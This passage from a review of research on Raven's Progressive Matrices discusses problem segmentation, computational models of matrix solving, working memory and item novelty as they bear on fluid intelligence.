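People with low fluid intelligence did poorly on the combined problems, even though they had little to remember and could draw each part as they went. Most of their errors disappeared in the separated layout. People with high fluid intelligence gained less. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017), a summary from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, where Duncan works, reports that scores on the modified test correlated strongly with scores on Cattell's Culture Fair test, a standard measure of fluid intelligence.

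### The same experiment with children

In *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 115 children aged 6 to 10 from four Irish primary schools. Each child did ten combined and ten separated problems. The researchers varied which problems appeared in which layout and which layout came first. They also measured fluid intelligence with two tests, one based on Cattell's and the other age-standardised.

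An experimenter first took the children through examples with one and two shapes, pointing to one shape at a time and explaining whether it changed along the top row. The children then practised alone before starting on the problems with three shapes. The researchers gave credit for each correct shape, so a child could score up to 30 points in each layout.

| | Combined | Separated |
|---|---|---|
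| Shapes drawn correctly | 56% | 89% |
| Wrong version of a shape, errors per child | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Shape left out, errors per child | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Time before starting to draw | 11.5 seconds | 6.8 seconds |

The most common error was to draw a version of the shape that appeared elsewhere in the grid, and the separated layout reduced this error more than any other. Some children copied the whole bottom-left cell. This is typical of young children, who tend to look mainly at the cell next to the gap and neglect the top row.

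The improvement was large, but unlike in adults, it was no larger for children with low fluid intelligence than for those with high. This held for both intelligence tests. The improvement was also no larger for younger children than for older ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that at this age all children may perform like adults with low fluid intelligence, who don't split the combined problems without help. The adults' pattern may also have a simpler explanation. People who already solve most of the combined problems have few errors left to eliminate, so almost any help would benefit low scorers more.

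Doing the separated problems first did not help children or adults with the combined ones. This is surprising if they lacked only the idea of taking one part at a time. But the instructions for both layouts had already recommended this, so the separated problems may have taught them nothing new. Some people seem unable to take a problem apart even when told to.

### The case for segmentation as the core of fluid intelligence

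Duncan and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from the adult results. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People deal with complex tasks by building them up from simple parts, so the first requirement is to divide the task into parts and attend to each separately.
2. The modified problems demand little memory, speed or combining of information, and they are trivial once a person has divided them.
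3. People with low fluid intelligence still do badly on them in the combined layout.
4. They improve dramatically when the layout divides the problem for them, so what they mainly lacked was the ability to divide it.
5. All organised behaviour requires such division, which explains why fluid intelligence predicts success in so many different activities.

The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *a core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021) describes standard tests of fluid intelligence as measuring the ability to organise a problem into separate, easily solved parts.

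The third step is the most impressive, because it is hard to explain by a lack of memory or time. The fourth is more doubtful, because the separated layout removes other difficulties along with segmentation. With only one shape in each cell, people don't have to work out which shapes correspond, aren't distracted by other shapes, and are less likely to forget one. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that the two layouts might still differ in their demands on working memory and speed.

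Duncan's team could reasonably reply that by segmentation they mean picking out a part and following it across the cells. Segmentation would then cover several operations that could vary independently from person to person. Keeping the three shapes together but giving each its own colour could help tell these operations apart. If colour helped as much as separate grids, the main difficulty would be knowing which shapes go together. If it helped less, the presence of the other shapes would matter as well.

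Children's scores on the test based on Cattell's correlated 0.40 with their scores on the combined problems and 0.37 with their scores on the separated problems. If some children score low on such tests mainly because they fail to divide the problems, dividing the problems for them should have weakened the correlation considerably. It hardly changed, even though most children did so well on the separated problems that their scores varied less, which tends to lower a correlation. Segmentation clearly affected how hard the problems were, but these results give little reason to think that it explains the differences between children.

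The argument also does not show how much of the Raven's test's difficulty comes from inducing rules. The modified problems used simple relations that the experimenters had explained in advance, but some of Raven's items use rules that a person may never have seen, such as distribution of two values.

Some support for the fifth step comes from a task without matrices. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017) had people look for targets according to several independent rules, only one of which applied at any moment. Adding more rules worsened the performance of people with lower fluid intelligence, although the rule they had to apply at any moment was no more complex. This suggests that they had trouble focusing on the current part of a larger task, which fits Duncan's theory, but they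 could equally have had trouble remembering a longer set of instructions.

*Fluid intelligence emerges from representing relations* (2022) proposes instead that fluid intelligence may amount to representing the key relations in a task, which requires firmly linking each object to its role in the relation. A divided problem might then be easier because there are fewer objects and roles to confuse. Both accounts predict that the separated layout will help, so the experiments described here can't show which is right.

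### A program that revises its own description of the figures

Carpenter's programs started with descriptions that people had already divided into sensible parts. *Modeling Visual Problem-Solving as Analogical Reasoning* (Lovett and Forbus, 2017) criticises this and describes a program that produces its own descriptions and changes them when they don't work. The program shows in detail what identifying and matching elements could involve.

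The program can describe a drawing as groups of objects, as single objects, or as the edges that make up an object. It begins with the broadest description, in which three similar squares in a row count as one group. It also records relations, such as whether one object is to the right of another or contains it. It compares two cells by matching their relations. Two objects correspond if they have the same role in the matched relations, even if they look different.

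If the objects don't match well, the program tries dividing them differently. Suppose the first cell has a square with an X inside it and the second has an hourglass made of two horizontal and two diagonal lines. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It matches the square with the hourglass and finds that the shapes differ but both have a horizontal edge at the top and bottom.
2. It breaks the two figures into their edges and compares again. The X now matches one of the diagonals in the hourglass, so the program breaks up the X as well.
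3. It finds that both cells have the same two horizontal edges and the same two diagonals, and groups these four edges into one object.
4. It now describes the first cell as an hourglass with a vertical line on each side, and the second as the hourglass alone.

People would probably not see an hourglass in the first cell by itself. The hourglass emerges only from the comparison, so Lovett and Forbus think that people revise their descriptions when a comparison fails rather than trying every possible description in advance. They call this step complex reorganisation. In the basic form, one object is wholly contained in another and the program only has to split the larger one.

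After describing the changes in the top two rows, the program compares the two descriptions. If they differ too much, it tries other ways of describing the rows, such as listing the objects without regard to which cell they are in. This lets it handle items where two independent series of figures appear in changing combinations.

The program solved 56 of the 60 items in the Standard test, which would put a person at the 75th percentile of American adults by 1993 norms. Lovett and Forbus also gave the three harder sets to students at Northwestern University. The 40 students in the analysis averaged 30 out of 36, equivalent to about 54 out of 60 on the full test. The four items the program failed were among the five hardest for the students.

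The experimenters helped the program with the first step by redrawing each item in PowerPoint, one shape per object, which determined where each object began and ended. They followed general principles of perception, preferring closed shapes and long straight lines. The program could revise their choices, but it doesn't model how a person first divides marks on paper into objects.

To find out what makes items hard for people, Lovett and Forbus switched off the program's operations, noted which items it could then no longer solve, and used the results to predict how often people failed 31 of the 3 × 3 items. In their first analysis, the two significant predictors were complex reorganisation and comparing the first cell of a row directly with the last. This analysis explained 48% of the variance in difficulty, and the figure rose to 63% when they also counted how many elements a person had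 to keep in mind while tracking changes. A third version explained 67%. In that version, the kind of reorganisation that added most to difficulty was the kind that stopped the program from working out the answer in advance, so that it had to try each option in the gap.

These percentages are probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers tried several sets of predictors on the same 31 items. Only two of those items needed complex reorganisation. The program compares the first and last cells when an element in one of them has no good match in the middle cell, which happens with figure addition and distribution of two values. Some of the difficulty attributed to this comparison could therefore come from the rules themselves. Still, like the redrawing experiments, the results suggest that items can be hard because of what a person has to do before finding a rule.

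The last item in the third set shows that perception can also cause trouble after a person has found the rule. The program solved it by its standard method, yet it was among the hardest for people. An object gets longer along each row, but only in the bottom row does it become long enough to overlap another object. The right answer therefore looks unlike anything in the grid, and Lovett and Forbus think this deters people from choosing it.

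Two of the items the program couldn't solve were hard because they depend on attributes that few people would think to examine, such as the number of edges in an object or whether the objects in a group have curved or straight sides. The program doesn't search for such new attributes, and the students often failed to find them too. On each of these two items, four options were each chosen by at least 10% of the students, which suggests that many of them were guessing.

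## Working out several rules and keeping track of them

Most of the hard items in Raven's test have several rules, so a solver who has matched the figures and found one rule usually has more to find. Carpenter and colleagues recorded students' eye movements and spoken remarks, which make it possible to follow their progress from the first rule to the last.

### One rule at a time

The clearest data come from items that use distribution of three values once, twice or three times, with no other rule except sometimes a constant. When an item used the rule twice, students stated the first rule about 10 seconds after starting and the second about 10 seconds after that. When it used the rule three times, about 24 seconds passed between statements. Saying a rule aloud takes far less time than these intervals, so the students were probably finding the rules one by one. They stated two rules together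 only four times, and in three of those cases the pause beforehand was about twice as long as usual.

Their eye movements support the same conclusion. The researchers counted row scans, in which people looked at all three cells of a row in succession, and pairwise scans, in which they looked back and forth between two cells.

| Rule tokens in the item | Row scans | Pairwise scans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
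| 2 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 25 | 16.2 |

Pairwise scans were about the same length however many rules an item had. Students handled complicated items by making more of these small comparisons. The averages come from correct answers by six of the better students, and those for items with three rules come from only five trials, but the researchers saw the same step-by-step approach in everyone they tested.

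Students made many errors because they stopped analyzing the item too soon. On items with two or three tokens of this rule, they left at least one relevant attribute unmentioned in 59% of the trials they got wrong and 20% of those they got right. When they got the item right, they had presumably noticed the attribute without saying so. Allowing for such omissions, the researchers estimate that about half of the errors came from an incomplete analysis.

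### A program that performs like the median student

Carpenter and colleagues wrote two computer programs to check that the steps they had described were enough to solve the items. FAIRAVEN was meant to match the median student and BETTERAVEN the best one. Both consist of productions, which are instructions of the form "if working memory contains this, do that". Working memory here is a store of what the program has detected and inferred so far. Each action changes the store's contents, which triggers further productions.

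FAIRAVEN has 121 productions. Nearly half of them inspect and compare figures, about 40% look for rules, and the rest produce the answer. It solves the sample item with shapes and lines as follows:

1. It reads the names of the figures in the first two cells of the top row, a diamond and a line in one and a square and a line in the other. It matches the two lines because they have the same name. The diamond and the square are left over, so it matches them with each other.
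2. It compares the second and third cells in the same way and matches the square with a triangle.
3. The three different shapes trigger the rule that each row has a diamond, a square and a triangle. For the lines, the program has so far noted only that every cell contains them.
4. It goes over the row again, taking in one more attribute each time. One pass yields the three line textures and the next the constant vertical orientation. A last pass finds nothing new.
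5. It treats the second row similarly and links its rules to those of the first. The lines are horizontal here and vertical above, so it adopts the more general rule that orientation stays the same within a row.
6. It applies the general rules to the bottom row, works out that the answer is a square with a dark oblique line, and finds this among the options.

FAIRAVEN includes every rule in the taxonomy except distribution of two values. It solved 23 of the 34 items, the same as the median student, and tended to solve the items that more students solved (a correlation of 0.67). But its success depended more sharply on an item's difficulty than people's did. It failed none of the easier items and 90% of the harder ones, while the six students closest to the median failed 17% and 70%, respectively.

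It had three weaknesses. It always tried to match every figure with one in the next cell, even when there was no match. It kept no record of its choices, so if matching by name failed, it could not go back and try another match. And when an item had three or four rule tokens, it often worked on all of them at once and could not keep them separate.

### A program that keeps track of its goals

BETTERAVEN has an additional set of 15 productions called the goal monitor. At the start of an item, the monitor sets the main goal of solving it, then sets subgoals under it, first to find all the rules in the top row, then to scan the row, then to compare neighbouring cells. It records which goals the program has reached and selects the next step. Carpenter's group calls this goal management.

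The program can use the record to backtrack. If a rule fails to account for the figures, the program can drop the rule, the attribute it selected or the match between figures, and try another. It can also match a figure with an empty place in the next cell, which it needs to do for the fifth rule, distribution of two values.

BETTERAVEN looks for only one rule at a time. It tries a constant first, then a progression, a distribution of three values, addition or subtraction, and finally a distribution of two values. Some regularities are much easier to find once others have been accounted for. In one item, both the program and the students found a distribution of two values more easily after explaining the other figures by addition.

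An experiment supports part of this order. Jan Maarten Schraagen, working in the same laboratory, gave people items that combined a progression with a distribution of two values. Each item had two versions, with the figures for the two rules swapped, so that neither rule always applied to the more noticeable figures. People found the progression first in 83% of the 86 usable reports.

BETTERAVEN solved 32 of the 34 items, all except the two that fit none of the five rules. For 52 of the 59 attributes that students described in the second experiment, the program found the rule that the better students gave most often.

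BETTERAVEN matched the students less well in its timing. It took about 23 processing cycles to find each further rule, whether the item had two rules or three. The students took more than twice as long per rule on items with three rules as on items with two. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that the program managed its goals too efficiently, since people evidently slow down when there is more variation left to explain.

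The fixed order of rules might also explain a difference between stronger and weaker students. On 21 items, some students described a change from one cell to the next, while others just listed the values in the row. The error rate was 31% with descriptions of change and 53% with lists of values. The highest scorers described changes 3.6 times as often as they listed values, while the lowest scorers did both equally often. BETTERAVEN also tries a progression before a list. Good solvers may have a settled order of preference that weaker ones lack, or they may simply notice more changes.

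### What happened when the researchers disabled parts of BETTERAVEN

To see which improvements mattered, the researchers removed the distribution-of-two-values rule from one version of the program. In three others they limited working memory, so that rules beyond the third, fourth or fifth pushed out some of the stored goals. The program then answered from an incomplete set of rules, as students sometimes do.

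| Version | Items solved out of 34 |
|---|---|
| BETTERAVEN | 32 |
| Room for five rules | 28 |
| Room for four rules | 24 |
| Without distribution of two values | 23 |
| FAIRAVEN | 23 |
| Room for three rules | 21 |

The versions with less memory failed mainly on items with many rule tokens, so a shortage of memory is enough to produce failures roughly like people's. But people could still fail those items for other reasons, such as matching the wrong figures.

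The effect of removing the distribution of two values rule from BETTERAVEN is harder to interpret. The program failed nine items it had solved before, but only six of them have this rule in the published classification. On the other three, BETTERAVEN had used the rule where the best students mostly described different ones. Its rule for addition and subtraction was less flexible than theirs, so it sometimes had to use distribution of two values instead. Most of the nine items also have several rule tokens, which makes the students' error rates harder to interpret too.

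### Sampling candidate rules

Neither program explains how a person discovers a rule. Both start with hand-written descriptions of the figures and a list of possible rules, and they recognise a rule when the comparisons fit a stored pattern. Carpenter and colleagues defend this by arguing that the students already knew four of the five rules and differed mainly in how well they could spot them among other variation. That seems fair for those four. But BETTERAVEN includes the fifth rule, distribution of two values, only because the researchers supplied it, so the program can't show how someone who has never met that rule might find it.

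Verguts, De Boeck and Maris (2000), in *Generation Speed in Raven's Progressive Matrices Test*, compare finding a rule to drawing balls from an urn. The solver draws a candidate rule, checks whether it fits, and draws another if it doesn't. Some people may have better rules to draw from or may draw faster, but Verguts and his co-authors concentrated on speed. The usual limit of 40 minutes for 36 items leaves about 67 seconds for each, so a faster person can try more rules.

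Suppose each draw produces the right rule with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finding it within *n* draws is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Speed should matter mainly on items whose rule is hard to find. If the rule is obscure and *p* is 0.05, going from ten draws to twenty raises the probability of success from 0.40 to 0.64. If the rule is obvious and *p* is 0.5, ten draws are already almost certain to succeed, so ten more add very little.

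To measure speed separately, the researchers gave 127 psychology students in Leuven the Advanced test and, a week later, a generation task. Each of its five items showed the first two patterns of a row. The students had to think of as many rules as possible that could complete the row, and draw the third pattern for each. A trivial variation, such as rotating a pattern by 90 degrees instead of 45, did not count as a new rule. The score did not depend on the quality of the rules, and the students had little to remember. The average student found between two and three rules per item, while the group as a whole found between 16 and 32.

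Students who produced many rules mostly chose the same ones as students who produced few, though the two groups differed noticeably on two of the five items. The generation score therefore mainly reflected speed rather than better ideas. It correlated 0.43 with scores on the Advanced test. Two outside raters had judged how hard it was to find the rule in some of the later Raven items. The generation score correlated 0.37 with success on four items they considered hard and 0.15 with success on four they considered easy.

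Verguts and colleagues argue that motivation or general speed can't explain this, since either should have helped on both sets of items. But the four hard items are all among the last five in a timed test, so people who work quickly are more likely to reach them with time left to think, which weakens the argument. Giving the same items without a time limit would test it better.

The study does support the idea that finding rules and keeping track of them are separate difficulties. The raters considered items 22 and 23 easy, although the published classification says they use the "distribution of two values" rule three and four times, respectively. An item can evidently have many rule tokens without its rule being especially hard to find. But the sampling account assumes that a person can only draw a rule that is already in the urn, so it explains why some people find a rule sooner than others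 but not where an unfamiliar rule comes from.

### The Tower of Hanoi

If goal management limits people on the matrices, it should also limit them on tasks with no rule to find. Carpenter and colleagues tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a pyramid of disks. The player has to rebuild the pyramid on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *N* disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 127 for seven.

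The researchers taught 45 students a strategy beforehand so they would not have to discover one. With three disks, the player starts with the goal of moving the largest disk to the target peg. The middle disk is in the way and has to go to the spare peg, but first the smallest disk has to go to the target peg. The player must therefore set three goals before making the first move and remember two of them while making it. The second move requires no new goal. Larger pyramids require longer chains of goals. Whenever a student departed from the strategy, the computer sounded a tone and the student had to take the move back.

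Errors on the puzzle correlated 0.77 with errors on the Advanced test, which is close to the correlation typically found when the same people take Raven's test twice. Among the 34 students who scored at least 20 out of 36 on the Advanced test, the correlation was 0.57. These students rarely made errors on moves that required no new goals. They made more when they had to set up new goals, and the increase was larger for those with lower Raven scores. Students with scores between 12 and 17 made errors on 13% of the moves that required no new goal and 66% of those that required one.

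This pattern within the puzzle is more informative than the overall correlation, since students who were merely careless would presumably have made more errors on the easy moves too. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.87 for a sample of 45 people. The sample included community college students, and its wide range of ability probably raised the correlation.

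The correlation is also awkwardly high for the theory. If performance on a puzzle with no rules to find accounts for most of the reliable differences in Raven scores, little is left for the ability to find rules to explain. Carpenter and colleagues reply that applying the strategy also takes some abstraction, because the player has to recognise smaller pyramids within many different arrangements of disks. That is plausible, but it means the puzzle doesn't measure goal management alone.

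### Whether working memory matters more on harder items

If each additional rule adds to the load on working memory, as the theory implies, then working memory capacity should matter most on the hard items, which tend to have more rules. Unsworth and Engle (2005) found instead that capacity correlated about equally with success at every level of difficulty. They attributed the correlation to control of attention, which they thought every item required equally. Wiley and colleagues (2011) similarly found that capacity correlated 0.25, 0.24, 0.33 and 0.21 with success on items with one, two, three and four rule tokens. These findings led many psychologists to abandon the idea that people solve the matrices by holding rules and goals in working memory.

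Little, Lewandowsky and Craig (2014), in *Working memory capacity and fluid abilities*, argue that such studies were unlikely to detect the effect. Wiley's team measured capacity with a single task, operation span, in which people check sums while remembering letters. Scores on any one task also depend on skills specific to that task, such as arithmetic, which weakens the correlation with other tests. In Wiley's study, the overall correlation between operation span and Raven scores was only about 0.33.

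To show why this matters, Little and his co-authors simulated groups of 255 people, giving each person a capacity score and a Raven score, with correlations between the two ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. They then distributed each person's correct answers over the 36 items so that every item had the success rate observed in Wiley's study. When the overall correlation was 0.3, capacity correlated about equally with success on all the items, as Wiley had found. When it was higher, the correlation grew stronger towards the end of the test. Almost everyone solves the first items, so success on them can't correlate much with anything, while the people who solve the last ones mostly have high totals.

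The researchers then tested 126 people at the University of Western Australia with four working-memory tasks. These were operation span, remembering letters while judging sentences, remembering the positions of dots, and updating a set of numbers by mental arithmetic. The combined score correlated 0.56 with the Advanced test. Its correlation with success on single items rose from about 0.13 at the start of the test to about 0.3 at the end. With operation span alone, the overall correlation fell to 0.36 and the rise was no longer statistically significant. A second study with the Standard test also found a rise.

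A 1993 study by the psychologist Timothy Salthouse fits less well. Capacity correlated 0.59 with Raven scores, but the correlation was not significantly stronger on harder items. Little and colleagues think the overall correlation was misleadingly high because Salthouse combined age groups from students to people in their seventies, and both capacity and Raven scores fall with age.

The simulation is a good reason not to reject the theory because of a flat correlation, but it also makes a rising correlation weaker evidence for the theory. The simulation contains no assumptions about rules or goals, so anything that correlates strongly with the total score, such as vocabulary or motivation, could show the same rise.

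The analysis of rule tokens is better evidence. It used the log odds of success, which reduces the problem of very easy items, and working memory capacity mattered more when an item had more tokens. The published estimates imply that the same advantage in capacity raised the log odds nearly twice as much with four tokens as with one. However, items with many tokens come late in the test and people had only 40 minutes, so part of this difference could reflect who still had time. Little and colleagues also note that the sampling account predicts a similar pattern, because trying more candidate rules helps most on hard items. Their results make it likely that working memory matters more as the number of rules increases, but don't show whether it holds goals, finished rules or candidate rules still being tested.

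### Two ways of choosing an answer

A person's strategy also affects how much they have to remember. In constructive matching, the solver works out the answer and then looks for it among the options. In response elimination, the solver compares the options with the grid and rules out those that don't fit. On the sample item, someone who had noticed that the bottom row needed a square could discard all but options 2, 5 and 8, then check how these three differed, without ever needing to imagine the complete answer.

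FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN both use constructive matching, as the higher-scoring students did. The lower-scoring students sometimes looked at the options before they had found the rules, especially on harder items. Lösche (2016), in *The Role of Rule Knowledge in Inductive Reasoning*, identified constructive matching by long looks at the grid and infrequent switches between the grid and the options. Lösche suggests that this strategy is more effective but puts extra load on working memory. If so, a large working memory capacity might help people partly by letting them use the better strategy.

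Some low scores also seem to reflect people's strategy on the test as much as their reasoning ability. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study of 425 US Navy recruits by Larson, Alderton and Kaupp, who presented the matrices in a training programme designed to discourage less analytic strategies. Among low scorers, the correlation between Raven scores and a broad aptitude test was 0.08 without the programme and 0.43 with it. The programme made no difference to the correlation among high scorers.

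Researchers have also looked for signs of strategy in people's wrong answers. Kunda and colleagues distinguish incomplete correlates (answers that are nearly right), repetition of a cell next to the gap, difference (choosing an option that stands out) and wrong principle. Among the British adults Forbes tested, incomplete correlates made up more than half the errors of people of average or high ability, while wrong principle errors were somewhat more common among low scorers. In Babcock's later study of 818 adults, low scorers showed no preference for any type. These results fit the idea that able people usually analyse an item but miss a detail, while others analyse it less.

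Such counts can mislead because the options are uneven. Every wrong option in the second item of the Standard test is a difference error, so anyone who fails it must make that error. Kunda and colleagues therefore compare the errors of a group with those expected from guessing:

*D*ₜ = Σᵢ(*g*ₜᵢ − *g*ᵢ*p*ₜᵢ) / Σᵢ*g*ᵢ.

Here *g*ᵢ is the number of errors on item *i*, *g*ₜᵢ is the number of those errors of type *t*, and *p*ₜᵢ is the share of the item's wrong options that are of that type. Suppose 70 people get an item wrong and two of its seven wrong options are repetitions. Guessing would produce about 20 repetition errors. If 30 people choose a repetition, the excess is 10 out of 70, or 0.14.

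When the researchers applied this method to real answers, the differences from guessing were small. Adults without autism made about 7 percentage points fewer repetition errors than guessing would produce, the largest departure in any group. Autistic adults made more repetition errors than other adults, but fewer than guessing would produce. Among children, with or without autism, no type of error differed from guessing by more than about 2 points. The method has no test of statistical significance, and averaging over 60 items may hide stronger tendencies on some items. Still, these results give little reason to infer a person's strategy from their overall mix of errors.

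Another reason for caution is that constructive matching can produce repetition errors, which might seem typical of someone who merely compares the options with the grid. Kunda and her co-authors wrote a computer program that uses constructive matching with images. It finds a transformation that turns one cell into another, applies it to the cells near the gap, and picks the option most like the result. The full program solves 50 of the 60 Standard items. The researchers produced 96 weaker versions by disabling various parts, and these made more repetition errors than guessing would. The program builds its answer from neighbouring cells, so a failed attempt often looks like one of them.

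Correct answers can be as ambiguous as errors. In 1981 White and Zammarelli found that a person could solve many Raven items by examining how the options vary, without looking at the grid. The error analysis depends on people having chosen the right option for the right reason.

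## What makes an item new to the solver

Psychologists treat the matrices as a measure of fluid intelligence because they assume the problems are new to the people solving them. But someone halfway through the test has already seen many grids, knows to look across the rows and has probably come across several of the rules. The next item may be new only in its figures.

### Four senses of novelty

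| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The drawings | The solver has seen rows of one, two and three dots and now sees one, two and three spirals |
| A rule | The solver has met only progressions and now needs a distribution of two values |
| A combination of known rules | The solver has met a progression and a distribution of three values in separate items and now has to find both in one |
| The kind of task | The solver has never seen a grid with a missing cell and doesn't know what would count as an answer |

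The spirals are the easiest case, because a solver who has already used "one more each time" only has to notice that it applies again. New drawings can even make an item easier, as Meo and colleagues found when they replaced Raven's figures with letters. The test takers had never seen those pictures, but they all knew the letters. A drawing can therefore be new because the solver has never seen it, or because it contains shapes the solver can't readily pick out. Only the second kind of novelty seems likely to cause much trouble.

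Whether a rule is new depends on how finely rules are divided. Squares growing along a row and dots increasing in number follow the same rule in Carpenter's taxonomy, but different rules in a list that has a separate rule for changes in size. Novelty also depends on how the solver sees the item. The row of arrows pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock contains nothing new for a solver who knows progressions and sees the arrow turning, but a solver who sees three separate directions needs the distribution-of-three-values rule.

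The novelty of a new combination of known rules is harder to assess. If people find one rule at a time, as the eye-tracking data suggest, two known rules together should be no newer to the solver than either alone. But the solver also has to decide which figures belong to which rule, and may not have practiced separating those two rules on earlier items.

Robert Sternberg, a psychologist then at Yale, studied unfamiliar kinds of problems. In one task, people had to predict what would become of the inhabitants of an imaginary planet, who might be born old and die young. A later paper, *If dancers ate their shoes* (Sternberg and Gastel, 1989), reported an experiment that kept the usual formats of intelligence tests but made the premises strange. One problem asks people to assume that the hand is the organ of hearing, then to complete "eye is to blinding as hand is to …" (the answer is "deafening").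 This case doesn't fit neatly into the table, because the format and the relation are both familiar and the difficulty lies in setting aside what one knows. Matrices seldom require that, since people know few facts about squares or lines that they would have to set aside.

Appearances can also mislead people about how new a problem is. Beckmann, Birney and Sternberg (2024), in *A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct*, distinguish three situations. In ostensible novelty, a problem looks unfamiliar but the solver's existing knowledge is enough. In obscured novelty, it looks familiar but requires a new approach. In honest novelty, it looks new and is new. Their task for ostensible novelty presents an analogy in words, then keeps the first pair of words and replaces the second pair with numbers or shapes. The rule stays the same, and people do best if they don't look for another. Their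 task for obscured novelty asks people to classify a set of numbers by their numerical properties, then rearranges the same numbers so that only the shapes of the digits provide a rule.

The row of spirals is a mild case of ostensible novelty. Item 28 of Advanced Set II, where the natural grouping by name doesn't reveal the rule, is closer to obscured novelty. Beckmann and colleagues argue that ordinary intelligence tests seldom require people to break out of a routine, and so give them little opportunity to show how they deal with novelty. Item 28 suggests that the matrices sometimes do require this, but the test has few such items, and the total score doesn't show who solved them.

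### The same item and different solvers

Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) define a problem's novelty relative to the knowledge and skills of the person solving it. A programmer who uses "exclusive or" every day may recognise a distribution of two values almost at once, while someone else has to work out the idea during the test. Nobody can therefore judge an item's novelty from the item alone. The test designer knows which rules appeared in earlier items but not what people learned before the test, which varies with schooling, generation and culture.

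The Norwegian psychologist Kjell Raaheim held that a situation is a real problem when its novelty to the person falls between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the situation is so familiar that the person acts from habit. It becomes a problem when something in it deviates from what the person expects. Above the upper threshold, the person recognises no familiar pattern and has nothing to work from. Both thresholds depend on how the individual interprets the situation. Sternberg and Gastel cite Raaheim in support of a similar view, that tasks of intermediate novelty may be good measures of intelligence.

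The matrices include items near both thresholds. Almost everyone solves a single progression in dots. At the other extreme, many of Lovett and Forbus's students seem to have guessed on the two Standard items that depend on unlikely attributes, such as how many edges an object has.

Part of the case for intermediate novelty is a case for intermediate difficulty. If a proportion *p* of people solve an item, the variance of their scores on it is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when half of them succeed and about 0.05 when 95% do, so an item that nearly everyone passes or fails can't separate people well, whatever the reason. To show that novelty itself matters, a researcher would have to compare items that are equally hard but differ in novelty.

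Sternberg and Gastel gave 60 Yale undergraduates 216 verbal analogies, classifications and series. Half of the problems came with a premise to read beforehand. Half of those premises were false, such as "Sparrows play hopscotch", and the rest were ordinary facts, such as that beds have sheets. The problems with premises measured fluid ability better than the problems without. Since many of those premises were ordinary, the advantage may have come from having to remember an extra piece of information and judge whether it was relevant, rather than from novelty. The experiment also did not vary novelty by degrees, from slight to extreme, so it could not show that tests work best when their items are moderately novel.

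### The argument that the test measures how people handle novelty

The usual interpretation of the matrices rests on an argument with three premises:

1. People do not know the rules before they start.
2. People's scores differ mainly because some are better than others at discovering the rules.
3. The items stay new throughout the test, so people have to keep discovering.

If all three are true, the total score measures how well a person handles new problems.

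In one sense people don't know the rules of the matrices, because nobody tells them. Lösche contrasts this with working-memory tasks, which give people all the information they need and are hard only because there is so much to hold in mind. But people can know a rule without being told that it will be on the test. Carpenter's students could all describe four of the five rules on at least some items, and they had presumably been counting upwards and sorting things into threes since childhood. If almost everyone could immediately solve single-rule items with very plain figures before the test, that would show that they already knew the rules. The premise that the rules are unknown seems safest for distribution of two values, which some students never described.

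A weaker version of the premise, that people don't know which rules the next item uses, is almost certainly true. But it describes a search through familiar rules, much like the drawing of balls from an urn that Verguts and colleagues proposed. Finding the right rule this way is a more modest achievement than working out one that is new to the solver.

The claim about score differences would be doubtful if people differed just as much, and in the same order, on tasks with nothing to discover. Some evidence suggests this. Students who did well on the Advanced test also tended to do well on the Tower of Hanoi, where they already knew the strategy, and people with low fluid intelligence did badly on Duncan's combined problems although they knew what relations to look for. But students who thought of possible rules faster tended to score higher on the Advanced test, and Lösche found that explaining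 the rules in advance raised children's scores considerably. So having to discover the rules does lower scores. A higher average does not show that discovery explains the differences between people, though, because their ranking would stay the same if everyone gained five items.

The test has many items but few rules, which makes it difficult to claim that the items stay new. The repetition is easiest to see in Embretson's test, because each item has a published specification. Only four of its 34 items (numbers 1, 2, 6 and 24) contain a type of rule that no earlier item has used. Ten contain a new combination of types, or 14 if the number of tokens counts as part of the combination. Between items 7 and 23, no item has a new combination of types. Every item counts as new if new drawings are enough, but none after item 24 does if a new type of rule is required.

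If repetition matters, the total score mixes success at the first attempt at a new task with eventual success after long practice, two abilities that Spearman distinguished, as Beckmann and colleagues note. Researchers have investigated whether repetition matters within one sitting by comparing items with new combinations to items with old ones, and by following each rule from its first appearance to its last.

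### New and repeated combinations

In a 2011 study, Wiley and colleagues found no link between the number of rules in an item and the importance of working memory. They proposed that working memory matters more when an item combines rules in a new way. They attributed this to interference from rules learned early in the test, which come to mind when a later item requires something else. To solve the later item, people have to ignore the old solutions, and those with a large working memory capacity should be better at this. Capacity should therefore correlate more strongly with success on items that have new combinations.

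Eleven of the 36 items in Advanced Set II, ranging from item 2 to item 35, were classified as new because they use a new rule or a new combination of old rules. Working memory capacity correlated 0.39 with success on these items and 0.26 with success on items that repeated earlier combinations. This difference fits the prediction, but the two sets of items also differ in other ways. The new items include item 28, which has misleading groupings, and item 18, which fits none of Carpenter's five rules. The result also can't show whether new rules or new combinations matter, because the classification groups them together.

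Wiley's team then gave 25 people items with new combinations and another 25 people items with repeated ones. This time the correlations with capacity were 0.62 and 0.02. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time, but groups of this size give very rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.30 to 0.82 for the first correlation and about −0.38 to 0.41 for the second.

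Harrison, Shipstead and Engle (2015) ran a larger experiment with 208 people. They counterbalanced the order of the items, so that a combination could be new to some people and a repeat for others. This removed the main weakness of the earlier comparison, because a misleading drawing is equally misleading wherever it comes in the test. Capacity correlated 0.36 with success on new combinations and 0.50 with success on repeated ones, the reverse of what Wiley's team had found. They also repeated the earlier study with 99 people and again failed to find a stronger correlation for new combinations.

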